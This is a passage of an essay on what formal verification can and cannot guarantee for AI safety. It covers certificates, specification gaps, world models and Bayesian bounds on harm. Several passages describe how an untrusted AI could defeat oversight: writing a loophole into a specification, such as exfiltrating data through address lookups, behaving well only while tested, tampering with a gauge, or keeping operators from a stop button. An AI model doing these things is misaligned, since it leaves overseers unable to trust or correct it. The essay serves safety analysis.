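Even so, a separate check is useful, because verification tools make mistakes. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) list bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in third-party software among the causes. They modified the existing tool Storm to output a certificate with its answer. For an upper limit on the chance of reaching a bad state, the certificate is a table like the one for the basin, and it is checked state by state. They also proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that their certificates are sound, and generated a verified checker from the proof.

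In one example in Mallik and Žikelić's paper, a number s changes at each step by the sum of an action between 0 and 0.6, an unknown constant u between −0.25 and −0.125, and a random amount that averages −0.25. The paper gives a certificate, 0.011s − u − 0.00002, that is meant to show that s has at least a 10% chance of never exceeding 90, whatever the actions. But if the policy always picks the largest action, s rises by between 0.1 and 0.225 a step on average. The certificate then rises too, so as printed it fails the paper's fourth condition. This may be only a misprint, and it doesn't affect the general theorems. A reader can find the problem with a few lines of arithmetic, without knowing anything about the tool that produced the certificate.

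### Which AI work the checker covers

AI systems could do four jobs in this framework, and the checker treats them very differently.

| Job | In the basin example | What a passed check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the world model | Estimating the 0.4 from rain and pump records | Nothing about the real basin |
| Drafting the specification | Proposing "never reaches 10" | Nothing about what the town needs |
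| Training the policy | Deciding when to use full power | That the policy meets the limit within the model |
| Finding the certificate | Coming up with V | That the certificate is valid |

Writing the world model may be the largest of these jobs. In Dalrymple's thesis, AI systems extract data from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, turn scientific papers into mathematical models, and discuss proposed changes with people much as programmers review one another's code. The checker can confirm that the model is well formed. It can also check a proof that a simple model allows everything a more detailed one does, for example that the one-mark-a-minute basin model allows every behaviour in a full simulation of the pipes. But it can't compare either model with the actual basin, so the 3.9% limit may be wrong if the true chance of a rise is above 0.4.

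Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems draft specifications, criticise them and look for cases where two drafts disagree. One draft might forbid the water from ever reaching 10, while another allows it to stay there for less than a minute. An AI system can describe a storm that would break the first rule but not the second, and a program can confirm this. Someone in the town still has to decide whether a brief overflow is acceptable.

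The check on the policy establishes that it is safe, but not that it performs well, so a policy that wastes electricity can still pass. Dalrymple's plan also includes specifications for task success, which would let the checker enforce a minimum standard of performance.

The search for certificates is the only step that requires no trust in the AI system, provided the checker is sound. That search is part of verification, so people still have to validate the world model and the specification.

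For the basin at full power, an AI system that kept looking for better certificates could lower the proved limit from 3.9% to 2.2% at best, because 2.2% is the actual risk in the model. Full power is already the best policy that M allows, so the town would need stronger pumps to reduce the risk further.

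## Why a proved specification can still be wrong

The flood basin's certificate shows that the policy meets the town's specification, but it can't show that the town asked for the right thing. The same problem arises in much simpler software, such as a program that sorts numbers.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a sorting program and a proof that it meets its specification. The specification requires only that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. The AI system delivers a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers to be out of order, so the program meets the specification and Lean would accept the proof.

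The obvious repair is to require the output to have the same elements as the input. But if that only means that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. A shop that sorted its sales this way would lose every repeated amount. The output has to contain each number exactly as often as the input does, which makes it a permutation of the input. In Lean, the repaired specification is:

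```
∀ xs : List Nat, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

In words, for every list xs of natural numbers, `sort xs` is a permutation of xs in which no number is larger than a later one. Each input now has exactly one correct output.

People want more from a program than correct output, but the formula only relates outputs to inputs. A program could satisfy it by trying every possible order of the list until it found the sorted one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion orders, so at a billion orders a second the search could take 77 years. In a language that lets any function use the network, another program could satisfy the formula and also send a copy of the list to a stranger.

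A specification can be wrong, incomplete or vacuous. A wrong specification requires something people don't want. For example, a sorting specification is wrong if it requires each number to be strictly smaller than the next, because no permutation of 3, 1, 3 meets it. An incomplete specification requires only things people want but also permits things they would reject, as "the output is in order" does. A vacuous specification rules out nothing. Every program meets "If the list has fewer than zero elements, the output is in order", even though it looks like a requirement about sorting.

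When a specification requires too much, the error is often noticed because the prover can't find a proof or, as with nine statements in the NTP4VC benchmark, proves that the statement is false. Requiring too little only makes the proof easier, so an AI prover rewarded for accepted proofs has no incentive to report that a specification is too weak.

### Why a proof can't close the gap

It might seem that another proof could settle whether a specification matches what people want. It can't, for the following reason:

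1. What people want starts out as something informal, such as an idea, a conversation or a contract in English.
2. A proof checker works only on formal statements.
3. To check the specification against what people want, someone must therefore write down what they want as a formal statement.
4. That statement is itself a specification, and it too may fail to match what they want.

People have to judge at least one formal statement informally, however many they add. This argument is much older than AI provers. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, called it self-evident that the step from an informal requirement to a formal program must itself be informal, and were surprised that some of their colleagues disagreed.

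Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, proposed that computer scientists call what such proofs establish "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", because a proof shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. His example is a program that factors a number C, with a specification that asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves that the program meets the specification, enters 14 and expects 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14. Excluding 1 doesn't solve the problem, because −1 and −14 also multiply to 14. Excluding negative numbers as well leaves no answer for 13, which is prime, so primes need a rule of their own.

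Physical objects are harder to specify than a factoring program, which is a mathematical object. Smith also imagines a contract for a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 degrees, uses at most 200 watts and costs less than $100 to make. A cold plastic bag might qualify, and so might a refrigerator that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator would violate the contract if its owner unplugged it or ran a toaster inside it. Contracts between people still work because both sides read them with common sense, but a proof checker applies only the formula.

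This argument shows that some informal judgement always remains, but it doesn't show that the judgement is difficult. Anyone can see what "even" means in the doubling theorem, for example. Software without a proof also has a gap between what people want and what they wrote down. That gap is larger because people have to compare the whole program with their intentions, instead of just its specification. Smith considered the proofs very useful. They require programmers to state their assumptions, and he thought that people often find bugs while attempting a proof.

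### What the early critics got wrong

De Millo and colleagues also had a broader objection, which has held up less well. They thought mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they explain the proof to colleagues, look for mistakes, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. They assumed nobody would do this with a tedious 20,000-line proof about a program, and concluded that program verification was "bound to fail". They also predicted that no verifier would ever accept a real-life program, because anything so complex contains mistakes.

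The verified seL4 kernel and CompCert compiler proved that prediction wrong. People also don't need to read a proof if a small trusted kernel checks it. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in *Letter to the Editor*. In a later comment on that reply, he says the paper made excellent observations but reached some wrong conclusions because of red herrings. He also thinks it attacked a view of verification that only naive supporters held, although he admits there were quite a few of them.

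In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs", De Millo and colleagues noted that the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates to compute its payroll, including one for driving uphill and one for driving downhill, and that specifications for real systems change daily or even hourly. A prover can redo a proof overnight after such a change, but someone still has to work out whether the new rules are the right ones. The social process they described, in which mathematicians come to trust a result by using and examining it, may also matter more for statements than for proofs. Mathematicians had already used and examined the definitions behind the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, whereas a company's new specification has no such history.

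They also warned that a proof can make people careless. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for handling errors while a program runs, because "runtime software errors should not occur in verified programs". If the specification of such a program leaves out an important case, nothing is in place to limit the damage.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can verify algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which cause physical events in a computer. A completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was therefore "not even a theoretical possibility". His objection concerns the machine rather than whether the specification matches what people intended. The sorting program that returns an empty list would pass its proof even on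 a flawless computer.

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise describes the angry debate that followed. Three of Fetzer's critics replied that verification aims at highly accurate predictions about running programs, as a physical science does. Barwise thought they had given up too much. He saw verification as applied mathematics, in which a proof rigorously establishes something about a mathematical model, but we usually have to learn from experience how well the model fits reality. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims verification makes testing unnecessary.

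Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", a proof that a real program meets it takes one step. This refutes the claim that verifying a program is impossible, but the proof would be useless to anyone who runs the program, because every program meets such a specification.

### Bugs in verified systems

The best evidence on how often such problems occur in practice comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Each came with machine-checked proofs. The search found 16 bugs:

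| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A requirement to carry out each request only once was missing |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported that a program had passed when the prover had in fact crashed |
| Shim layer (unverified code between the proved program and the operating system) | 11 | The code deleted an old backup before it had safely written the new one |
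| Proved protocols | 0 | None |

IronFleet's specification didn't require a server to recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Suppose a client asks a server to withdraw £100, gets no answer because the network is faulty, and sends the request again. Without this protection, the server could withdraw the money twice. IronFleet's program included the protection, but Fonseca and colleagues switched it off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

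IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, but they didn't consider this a bug. They had known about the omission, and in their view linearizability, the property they had set out to prove, doesn't include that requirement. Fonseca and colleagues answered that programmers who build on such a system generally expect it to do so. Both groups could accept the proof and still disagree about whether the specification was right.

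The other specification bug was in a test for Chapar. In the test, one user uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded". Anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. But when the post said "Uploaded", the test checked whether the post was non-empty instead of checking the photo, so it could never fail.

Neither specification bug made the existing systems misbehave, because the programs did more than their specifications required. Human programmers often write sensible code even when the requirements are incomplete. But an AI system told to make the IronFleet server faster might delete the code that recognises repeated requests, and the server would still pass verification.

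Specification problems account for two of the 16 bugs, or 13 if the specification includes the proved code's assumptions about the unverified code around it. All 11 shim-layer bugs arose because that code did not behave as assumed. For example, Verdi's server assumed that a single read from the network always returned a complete request, so a request that arrived in pieces could crash it.

The results also support the case for verification. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, although protocols are hard to implement. They found 12 in a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, but finding no protocol bugs in eight months of searching is still impressive. They attribute this to redundancy, since a proved component can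 depart from its intended behaviour only if the program has a bug and the specification or verifier has a matching bug that hides it.

That redundancy depends on the two bugs arising separately. De Millo and colleagues had already insisted that a proof is valuable only if people derive the program and the specification independently. When one AI system writes both, a single misunderstanding can cause both bugs, and a dishonest system can make them match on purpose.

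Bugs also differ from accidents, since most bugs hurt nobody. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". This is an expert's judgement rather than a count, but if it is roughly right, proving that software meets its requirements would not remove the main cause of such accidents.

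### When an AI system writes the specification

AI systems can translate English into Lean, so people may want them to write the specifications too. One company tried this with VEIL, a cryptographic system that lets someone prove a computation is correct without revealing the data behind it. The design relied on thirty pages of mathematics not yet peer-reviewed. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrote the definitions, theorem statements and proofs, and people reviewed the definitions and statements over dozens of rounds. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes what went wrong.

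One recurring error was to swap the order of "for every" and "there exists". "For every lock, there is a key that opens it" is true of any ordinary street. "There is a key that opens every lock" means that a single key opens them all. In Lean the two versions differ only in the order of a few symbols, and both are well-formed, so Lean reports no error for either.

Claude also defined attackers that were too weak. In a protocol with several rounds of messages, a real attacker can remember everything from earlier rounds, but Claude's definition left out some of that information. A valid proof of security against the weaker attacker may still leave users exposed to a real one.

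The reviewers often missed these mistakes when they just read the code. They found most of them only after they had Claude build a page that showed each Lean statement beside its English counterpart. A few lines of Lean are easy to compare with an English theorem, but Dalal says a full cryptographic protocol can require auditing a thousand lines. He recommends writing the definitions and statements by hand and using AI only for the proofs.

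The project was still worthwhile. It uncovered a real error in the paper, which had claimed a stronger form of privacy for one protocol than the protocol provides. The human work took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with about ten times for a typical formalisation by hand. Dalal's account shows that two capable models made mistakes that Lean accepted and human readers tended to overlook. It covers one project and gives no error rates, so it can't show how often AI systems mistranslate a statement, and newer models may well do better.

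As far as Dalal could tell, all of these were honest mistakes. When an error in a definition weakened a theorem, Claude still proved the stronger version from the paper along the way. A proof that establishes more than its final statement requires may therefore hint that the statement is too weak. But a system trying to mislead its reviewers would have no reason to include the stronger result.

Suppose a company wants a proof that its AI agents can't send data outside its network without approval, and it lets an untrusted AI system write the specification. The system defines "sending" as opening a connection to an outside computer. But a program has to look up a website's address before connecting to it, and the lookup contains the site's name. An agent could look up a made-up site name that contains a password, and whoever runs the server that answers for that name would receive the password.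 The proof would still be valid, and the definition might look reasonable to anyone who didn't know this trick.

The company now has to trust either the AI system or its own reviewers. In her rewrite of the Safeguarded AI thesis, Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The reviewers have to find every serious flaw in the specs and assumptions, because a dishonest author needs only one to go unnoticed.

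### Ways to review a specification

Dalal's advice to write specifications by hand works best when they are short. But even for a one-line specification such as "No agent sends data outside without approval", reviewers have to read the definitions of "send", "data", "outside" and "approval", and whatever those depend on. They need to know both Lean and the subject, since a Lean expert who has never heard of address lookups would probably approve the faulty definition of "sending".

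Comparing separately written drafts of a specification can expose a disagreement, as with the two rules about a brief overflow of the flood basin. If the drafts are equivalent, a prover can show it, but both can still leave out the same requirement, as two sorting specifications might both leave out running time. Two copies of one AI model are especially likely to miss the same thing, and if they are dishonest they may agree on the same loophole.

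Reviewers can also check what follows from a specification. From the repaired sorting specification, a prover can show that the output is as long as the input and that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. It can also show that each input has only one acceptable output, so the specification fully determines the output. Reviewers can rule out impossible requirements by proving that at least one program meets the specification.

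The same method can expose a bad consequence. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter that adds one for each request, then proved that a single request could bring the counter to any value. Anyone can see that this is wrong without understanding the rest of the specification. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who didn't write the specification write such checks. But a check can only reveal a problem related to something its author thought to ask about.

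One way to test a specification is to seed a bug in the program. A tool damages the program, for instance by deleting a line, and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. DeepMind tested its specifications for Signal in a similar way, by restoring two old bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes random changes, and tried it on three functions in IronFleet. It needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that switched off the protection against repeated requests and still passed. Someone has to check each change that passes, because some are not evidence of a problem. For example, deleting a line that only makes the program faster may be harmless.

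Untrusted AI systems could do much of this work. Reviewers could ask them for a program that meets the specification but does something people would hate. For the original sorting specification, one of them might submit the program that returns an empty list. The proof checker can confirm that the program meets the specification, and anyone who runs it can see that it is useless, so neither conclusion depends on the AI system's honesty. Ammann similarly hopes AI tools will show people who audit specifications edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. But reviewers learn less if the AI systems find nothing, because the systems may have missed a problem or withheld it.

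Reducing the number of specifications that anyone has to trust also helps. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay on end-to-end verification, gives the example of a verified internet-controlled lightbulb. It has a program, a compiler and a processor, and each layer relies on a description of the layer below. Suppose the program tries to read the 101st item in a list of 100. The program's proof may assume that this returns a harmless default value, while the compiler's proof may assume that it never happens, which lets the compiler remove safety checks. Each proof is valid by itself, but the lightbulb may misbehave.

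If engineers instead prove one theorem about the whole lightbulb, the conflict makes that proof fail. If the proof succeeds, any mistakes in the descriptions between the layers don't affect the theorem, so reviewers don't need to read those descriptions. This can save a lot of work, because the definition of a programming language may fill a book, while the description of what the lightbulb should do fits on a page. Reviewers still have to check that page and the description of the hardware.

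Finally, people can run the verified system and see whether they like what it does. Paulson reports that the seL4 team still tests verified code, partly to confirm that the kernel offers other programs the interface its designers intended. Such tests can reveal a bad specification that the proofs did not reveal. But an AI that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over, so this method works better for an operating system kernel than for an untrusted AI.

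### Harm, honesty and accepting correction

Formal verification works well for sorting because people can define exactly what a sorted list is. Alignment researchers most want guarantees about properties such as causing no harm, being honest and accepting correction, but none of these has an agreed formal definition.

A specification for accepting correction might require an AI system to halt within one second whenever someone presses its stop button. A system that locks the door to the room with the button meets this requirement, because nobody presses the button. The developers can add that the system must never keep anyone from the button, but the system might then talk its operators out of pressing it. Banning all such talk would be a mistake, since the operators would want to know if the system was landing a plane. So the specification has to distinguish giving a good reason from manipulation,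 and nobody knows how to write that distinction as a formula.

Specifications of honesty have similar problems. A system that says nothing satisfies a specification that only forbids false statements, just as an empty list satisfies one that only requires sorted output. If the specification also requires an answer to every question, a sales assistant asked whether a phone has any known faults could reply that most customers are very happy with it, which may be true but is meant to mislead. Forbidding such answers would require a formal account of what the listener will conclude and of what the system believes.

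Some limits on harm, like the one in Dalrymple's thesis, exclude whatever would have happened anyway. Such a limit requires someone to define what doing nothing means for the AI system. If the system has been adjusting a hospital's ventilators for a year, doing nothing might mean leaving the settings alone or switching the ventilators off. If it means switching them off, almost anything the system does to the patients on them will count as harmless, because they would have died anyway.

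The review methods can find some of these loopholes. People could ask AI systems for behaviour that meets a proposed definition of honesty but that most people would call a lie. They would probably get many useful examples, each of which could help improve the definition. With sorting, though, a prover could show that each input has only one acceptable output, and people could then stop looking for missing requirements on the output. Nobody knows how to state a similar theorem about honesty, so people would stop looking only when they ran out of ideas or patience.

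Independent drafts of a specification can also differ because their writers want different things. If two people disagree about whether repeated numbers should survive sorting, one of them has probably made a mistake, but if they disagree about whether a doctor's AI assistant may withhold a frightening diagnosis, both may understand the question perfectly well. Smith asked whose intention should count when citizens want peace, a president takes that to mean a strong defence, and a technician programs a response to a change in voltage. Ammann's programme also treats this as an open challenge, and aims to develop ways for the people affected by a specification to discuss the risks and combine their preferences.

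End-to-end proofs help little with these properties, because people would still have to review the definition of honesty or harm itself. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* expresses hope that the method will help with self-improving AI systems, but acknowledges that the top-level specification will remain difficult.

People can instead specify narrower properties that are easier to define. They might require that a signal from the stop button ends the AI system's process within a second, that no instruction the system runs can change the code handling that signal, and that every command it issues goes into a log it can't alter. AI systems could draft these specifications, look for loopholes in them and write the proofs, and engineers could review the result as they would for an operating system. A system that met all three requirements could still lie to its operators, but it would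 be harder for it to hide its commands or keep running after someone pressed the button.

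## Why a world model cannot be proved true

The certificate for the flood basin gives at most a 3.9% chance that the water overflows before the basin empties. That bound depends on an estimate, from rain and pump records, that the water rises in 40% of minutes when the pumps run at full power. Suppose weeds have since clogged the pump inlets, and the water now rises in 50% of those minutes.

The water is then as likely to rise as to fall, so its average level stays at 2. Since every run ends at either 0 or 10, one run in five must end at 10 to give that average. The real chance of an overflow is therefore 20%, four times the town's limit. The certificate still passes, because the checker uses the model's figure of 0.4 and no measurements from the basin.

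Much smaller errors matter too:

| True chance that the water rises in a minute | Chance of overflow from mark 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.2% |
| 0.43 | 4.8% |
| 0.45 | 7.7% |
| 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.55 | 38% |

If the engineers put 0.5 into the model, the checker would reject the old certificate. The hard part is knowing which number to put in, and they can't settle that with another proof. They could derive the 0.4 from a more detailed model of the pipes, pumps and rainfall, but that model would contain numbers of its own, which somebody would have to measure. *AI and World Models* (2026) makes the more general point that any proof of safety properties depends on the world, and so on a world model.

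### What evidence can establish

Nobody can prove the 0.4, but the engineers can estimate it from measurements. Suppose they record 750 minutes at full power, and the water rises in 300 of them. They can then conclude with 95% confidence that the true chance is at most about 0.43, which keeps the risk of overflow just under 5%. This is good support for the model, but it depends on the minutes being independent of one another, the pumps staying in the same condition and the next storm resembling the recorded ones.

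Engineers routinely rely on this kind of support. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. People tested steel, studied collapsed bridges and corrected their models, without proving that steel obeys the equations.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a way to combine a proof with evidence. If a policy provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. If each step is a minute and ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is 94% for an hour but only 24% for a day. More proof work by AI would not change either figure, because ε has to come from evidence about the model.

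### A proof that held while the hardware leaked

The seL4 kernel shows how a proof can survive while its model fails. *sel4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement* proved, for 8,830 lines of C code, that the kernel stops secrets from passing between programs through anything it stores. The proof did not cover the fine-grained timing of the hardware, and timing can carry a secret as follows:

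1. A spy program reads some of its own data. The processor keeps copies in its cache, a small memory that is much faster than the main one.
2. The kernel switches to a second program, which knows a secret and wants to leak it. To send a 1, this program reads a lot of its own data, which pushes the spy's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The kernel switches back to the spy, which times its own reads. Slow reads mean 1 and fast reads mean 0.

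Neither program accessed the other's memory, so the kernel enforced its access rules perfectly. The Spectre attacks, which became public in 2018, can even leak data from a program that wasn't written to leak it. They make the processor guess wrongly which of the program's instructions come next and run them early. The processor discards the results, but traces of the secret data stay in the cache.

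The theorem remained true because it is about a model of the processor without these timing effects. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions, including that about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the model predicts. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow, though the developers write, "We know this not to be the case." They still see the list as an advantage, since readers can examine a few specific assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code. But they accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and must be validated by other means.

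One remedy is a better model. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) describes work to prove that the kernel also prevents timing leaks. The kernel can give each program its own part of a cache. Where that is impossible, it can wipe the cache between programs and then wait until a fixed time, so that the length of the wipe reveals nothing. Earlier tests found that x86 and Arm processors lacked some of the instructions this needs, which left some channels that no software could close. The researchers therefore specified what the hardware must provide, and with ETH Zürich they now have a processor design that meets the specification. When the proofs are finished, they will cover timing on any chip that meets it, but someone will still have to establish that a particular chip does.

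The seL4 developers had at least named the gap before Spectre. An attacker would prefer a gap that nobody has listed, and an untrusted AI system that knows the world model can search for one.

### Dickson's case against physical guarantees

In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees about the physical world won't arrive soon for the AI threats that matter most. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers formally checked that the software had no internal faults of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

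Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that make synthetic DNA to come with a proof that they can't produce anything dangerous. Dickson thinks that showing a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers managed to simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro replied that proofs don't always need a simulation. A weight on a frictionless spring keeps the same total energy E. If the spring's stiffness is k, the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, however long it swings. The same argument works for anything else with a similar conserved quantity. Another participant in the discussion doubted that minds built from neural networks have one, and there is no obvious one for a virus in a human body either.

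His stronger reply is to prove something narrower. A DNA machine could refuse any sequence that lacks a regulator's digital signature, and its hardware could erase its keys if anyone tampered with it. The theorem would not need to include any biology. Dalrymple and colleagues give similar examples, such as AI chips that work only in a permitted area. This answers Dickson's objection by leaving the biological judgments to the regulator. The regulator can make mistakes, but this is still far better than a machine that makes any sequence for anyone.

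Narrow properties are easiest to prove when they concern the system itself. One commenter pointed out that proving a program secure against attack requires a description of the program and of what attackers can do. A proof that the program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database would also need a description of every database it might reach, including the bugs.

### Missing data and the machine on the bench

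Even a perfect set of physical laws would not predict anything without data about the starting state, and Dickson thinks researchers often can't get this data. He cites a project at Google that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Omohundro believes physicists already know the fundamental laws well enough for everyday conditions. But he, Dalrymple and their colleagues concede in a footnote that the laws alone aren't enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, which researchers have to infer from observations while allowing cautiously for uncertainty.

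How serious this problem is depends on the property being verified. The engineer with the water tank didn't need to know where any molecule was, because "at most 3 degrees a minute" covered every possibility, but we have no such limit for an unknown virus.

Dickson's last objection is that a valid proof doesn't show that the physical machine matches its description. Even with such a proof, the buyer of a DNA machine can't tell whether it is wired as described or whether somebody has added a hidden part. A chatbot's user knows even less, since any system could be answering at the other end of the connection. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require constant, intrusive inspections, which AI companies would probably refuse. Omohundro proposes tamper-detecting hardware and trustworthy records of where each component came from. Dalrymple and colleagues compare guarantees to nuclear treaties,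 which countries could sign because they could verify one another's activities. That comparison partly supports Dickson, because verifying a treaty takes inspectors as well as documents.

### Systems designed to be verified

Omohundro also objects to the choice of examples. Engineers build bridges that they can analyse with their equations, so they don't have to analyse every possible heap of steel. AI systems could likewise design bridges, programs and chips that can be proved to follow the engineering rules, and attach the proof to each design.

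A commenter answered that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still find a weakness. Omohundro agreed that current rules wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and he wants engineers to model possible attacks as well. This matters for the proposal to use untrusted AI labour, because the excellent record of modern bridges comes from designs by honest engineers and is much weaker evidence about designs by an AI system that may be looking for a flaw.

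Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies to the complaint that the world is too complex to model. One is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. I don't find that argument convincing as it stands.

A guarantee has to cover everything the system might do, which is harder than finding one harmful plan that works. The system's predictions may also be inside a network that nobody can audit. A better argument for world models is that every way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and in a world model those beliefs are at least written down where people can challenge them.

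Dickson also doubted that AI would help with the modelling in time, though he expected it to help with the proofs. The Signal proof bears out his expectation about proofs. It doesn't test his doubt about modelling, because it involved nothing harder to model than a processor and its operating system.

A DNA machine with a 1% chance of making a pathogen would be unacceptable, and people want near certainty that it won't make one. A company relying on trials alone would have to fill about three billion orders in a row without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a billion. A proof can reduce the number of trials needed by deriving the result from assumptions that are easier to test, such as how a lock or a circuit behaves.

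### Allowing for more than one model

Engineers who are unsure of the 0.4 can replace it with a range. If the model lets the chance of a rise be anything from 0 to 0.43, the exact overflow chances for 0.43 serve as a certificate for the whole range, and full power passes at 4.8%. This is conservative over-approximation, in which the model deliberately allows more than the engineers expect.

A wider range can lead the gatekeeper to reject an acceptable policy. With an upper end of 0.45, the limit is 7.7%, so the gatekeeper refuses full power. If the true chance is 0.4, the town gives up a policy with a real risk of 2.2%, and the backup may flood the neighbouring fields unnecessarily.

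*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the same trade-off for AI systems such as language models. An inner bound on the set of safe situations contains only safe ones, so a system that stays within it is safe but restricted. An outer bound also includes some dangerous situations. Developers usually have only a learned approximation, which may both exclude safe situations and include dangerous ones. *SafePred* (2026), a test of guardrails for AI agents that operate computers, found that weaker language models often rated reasonable exploration as high-risk. Stronger models predicted consequences well enough to clearly improve safety.

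### Bayesian bounds on harm

A range does not distinguish 0.43 from 0.40, even if there is little evidence for 0.43. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) weigh each theory of the world by the evidence. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, the other estimates may outweigh the correct one. If it always follows its most pessimistic member, it will never underestimate the harm, but a far-fetched theory can block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore follow the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

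Suppose two theories of the basin put the chance of a rise in any minute at 0.4 and 0.5, and each starts with a probability of 50%. After 100 minutes with 40 rises, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the 0.5 theory to about 12%. The average risk of overflow is then 0.88 × 2.2% + 0.12 × 20%, or about 4.3%, so a gatekeeper that used the average would approve full power. A cautious gatekeeper would still refuse, because the risk under the 0.5 theory is 20%.

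The gatekeeper can't stay cautious forever, so it needs a rule for dropping a theory. The rule comes from the same reasoning as the basin's certificate:

1. Divide 1 by the probability of the true theory, whichever that is. At the start, this gives 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.
2. As data arrive, this number doesn't rise on average. It is a supermartingale.
3. The chance that it ever reaches 40 is therefore at most 2/40, or 5%.
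4. So there is at least a 95% chance that the probability of the true theory never falls below 1/40, or 2.5%.

A gatekeeper that drops a theory only when its probability falls below 2.4% will therefore probably never drop the true one. If the water keeps rising in 40% of minutes, the gatekeeper drops the 0.5 theory after about 185 minutes and can then approve full power.

All this works only if the true theory is on the list. Suppose the real chance is 0.44. The evidence will gradually favour 0.4, the closer of the two listed values. The gatekeeper will then settle on a risk of 2.2% when the real risk is 6.1%, and more data would only make it more confident in the wrong figure.

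Data also can't distinguish between theories that predict the same observations. "The basin overflowed" and "the gauge recorded an overflow" fit the data equally well while the gauge works, and an AI system that only has to avoid recorded overflows could tamper with the gauge. Bengio and colleagues show that a cautious enough gatekeeper will very probably keep both theories until the recording first fails. If the theory about real overflows also counts tampering as harm, the gatekeeper can stop the system before it first tampers with the gauge.

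Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simple game in which an agent chooses among ten options and the machine explodes if the payout is too high. Guardrails that kept many theories of the reward rule prevented most explosions but blocked almost every move, so the agent earned little. Keeping only the likeliest theories allowed frequent explosions, and settings in between did about as well as averaging over the theories. The game had only 1,024 possible reward rules. A realistic system would need a neural network to estimate the probabilities, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. They list both this problem and excessive caution as unsolved.

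The game also shows why a limit on each action isn't enough. If every action carries a 10% risk of an explosion, the risk over 25 actions is 93%. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore sets one threshold for each answer and another for the whole deployment. It develops Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI", which forms theories about the world but does not act in it. Its theorems put an upper bound on the probability that training produces a predictor whose use, even with safeguards, raises the odds of harm by more than an agreed limit, which people still have to choose.

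### Watching for a wrong model

The gatekeeper's monitor immediately detects water doing something the model forbids, but it needs much longer to detect a wrong probability. If the true chance is 0.5, a monitor that waits until the readings favour 0.5 over 0.4 by 20 to 1 needs about 150 minutes on average. But from mark 2 the basin empties or overflows after an average of 16 minutes. The monitor would therefore have to combine readings from many storms, and one in five of those storms would flood the town. It often helps to monitor the assumptions behind a number as well as the number itself. Here, a flow meter on the pump inlets might reveal the weeds within seconds.

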